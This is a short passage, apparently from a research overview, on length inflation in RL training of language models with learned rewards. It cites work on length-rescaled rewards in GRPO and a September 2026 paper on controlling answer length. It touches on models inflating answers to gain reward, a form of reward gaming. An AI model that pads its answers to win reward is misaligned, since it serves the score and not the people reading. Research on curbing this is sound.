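Researchers are also still working on the length problem with learned rewards. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, answers grew throughout ordinary GRPO training. With rewards rescaled by length, they grew while quality was improving and became shorter once quality levelled off. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, released in September 2026, proposes another way to control the length of open-ended answers.
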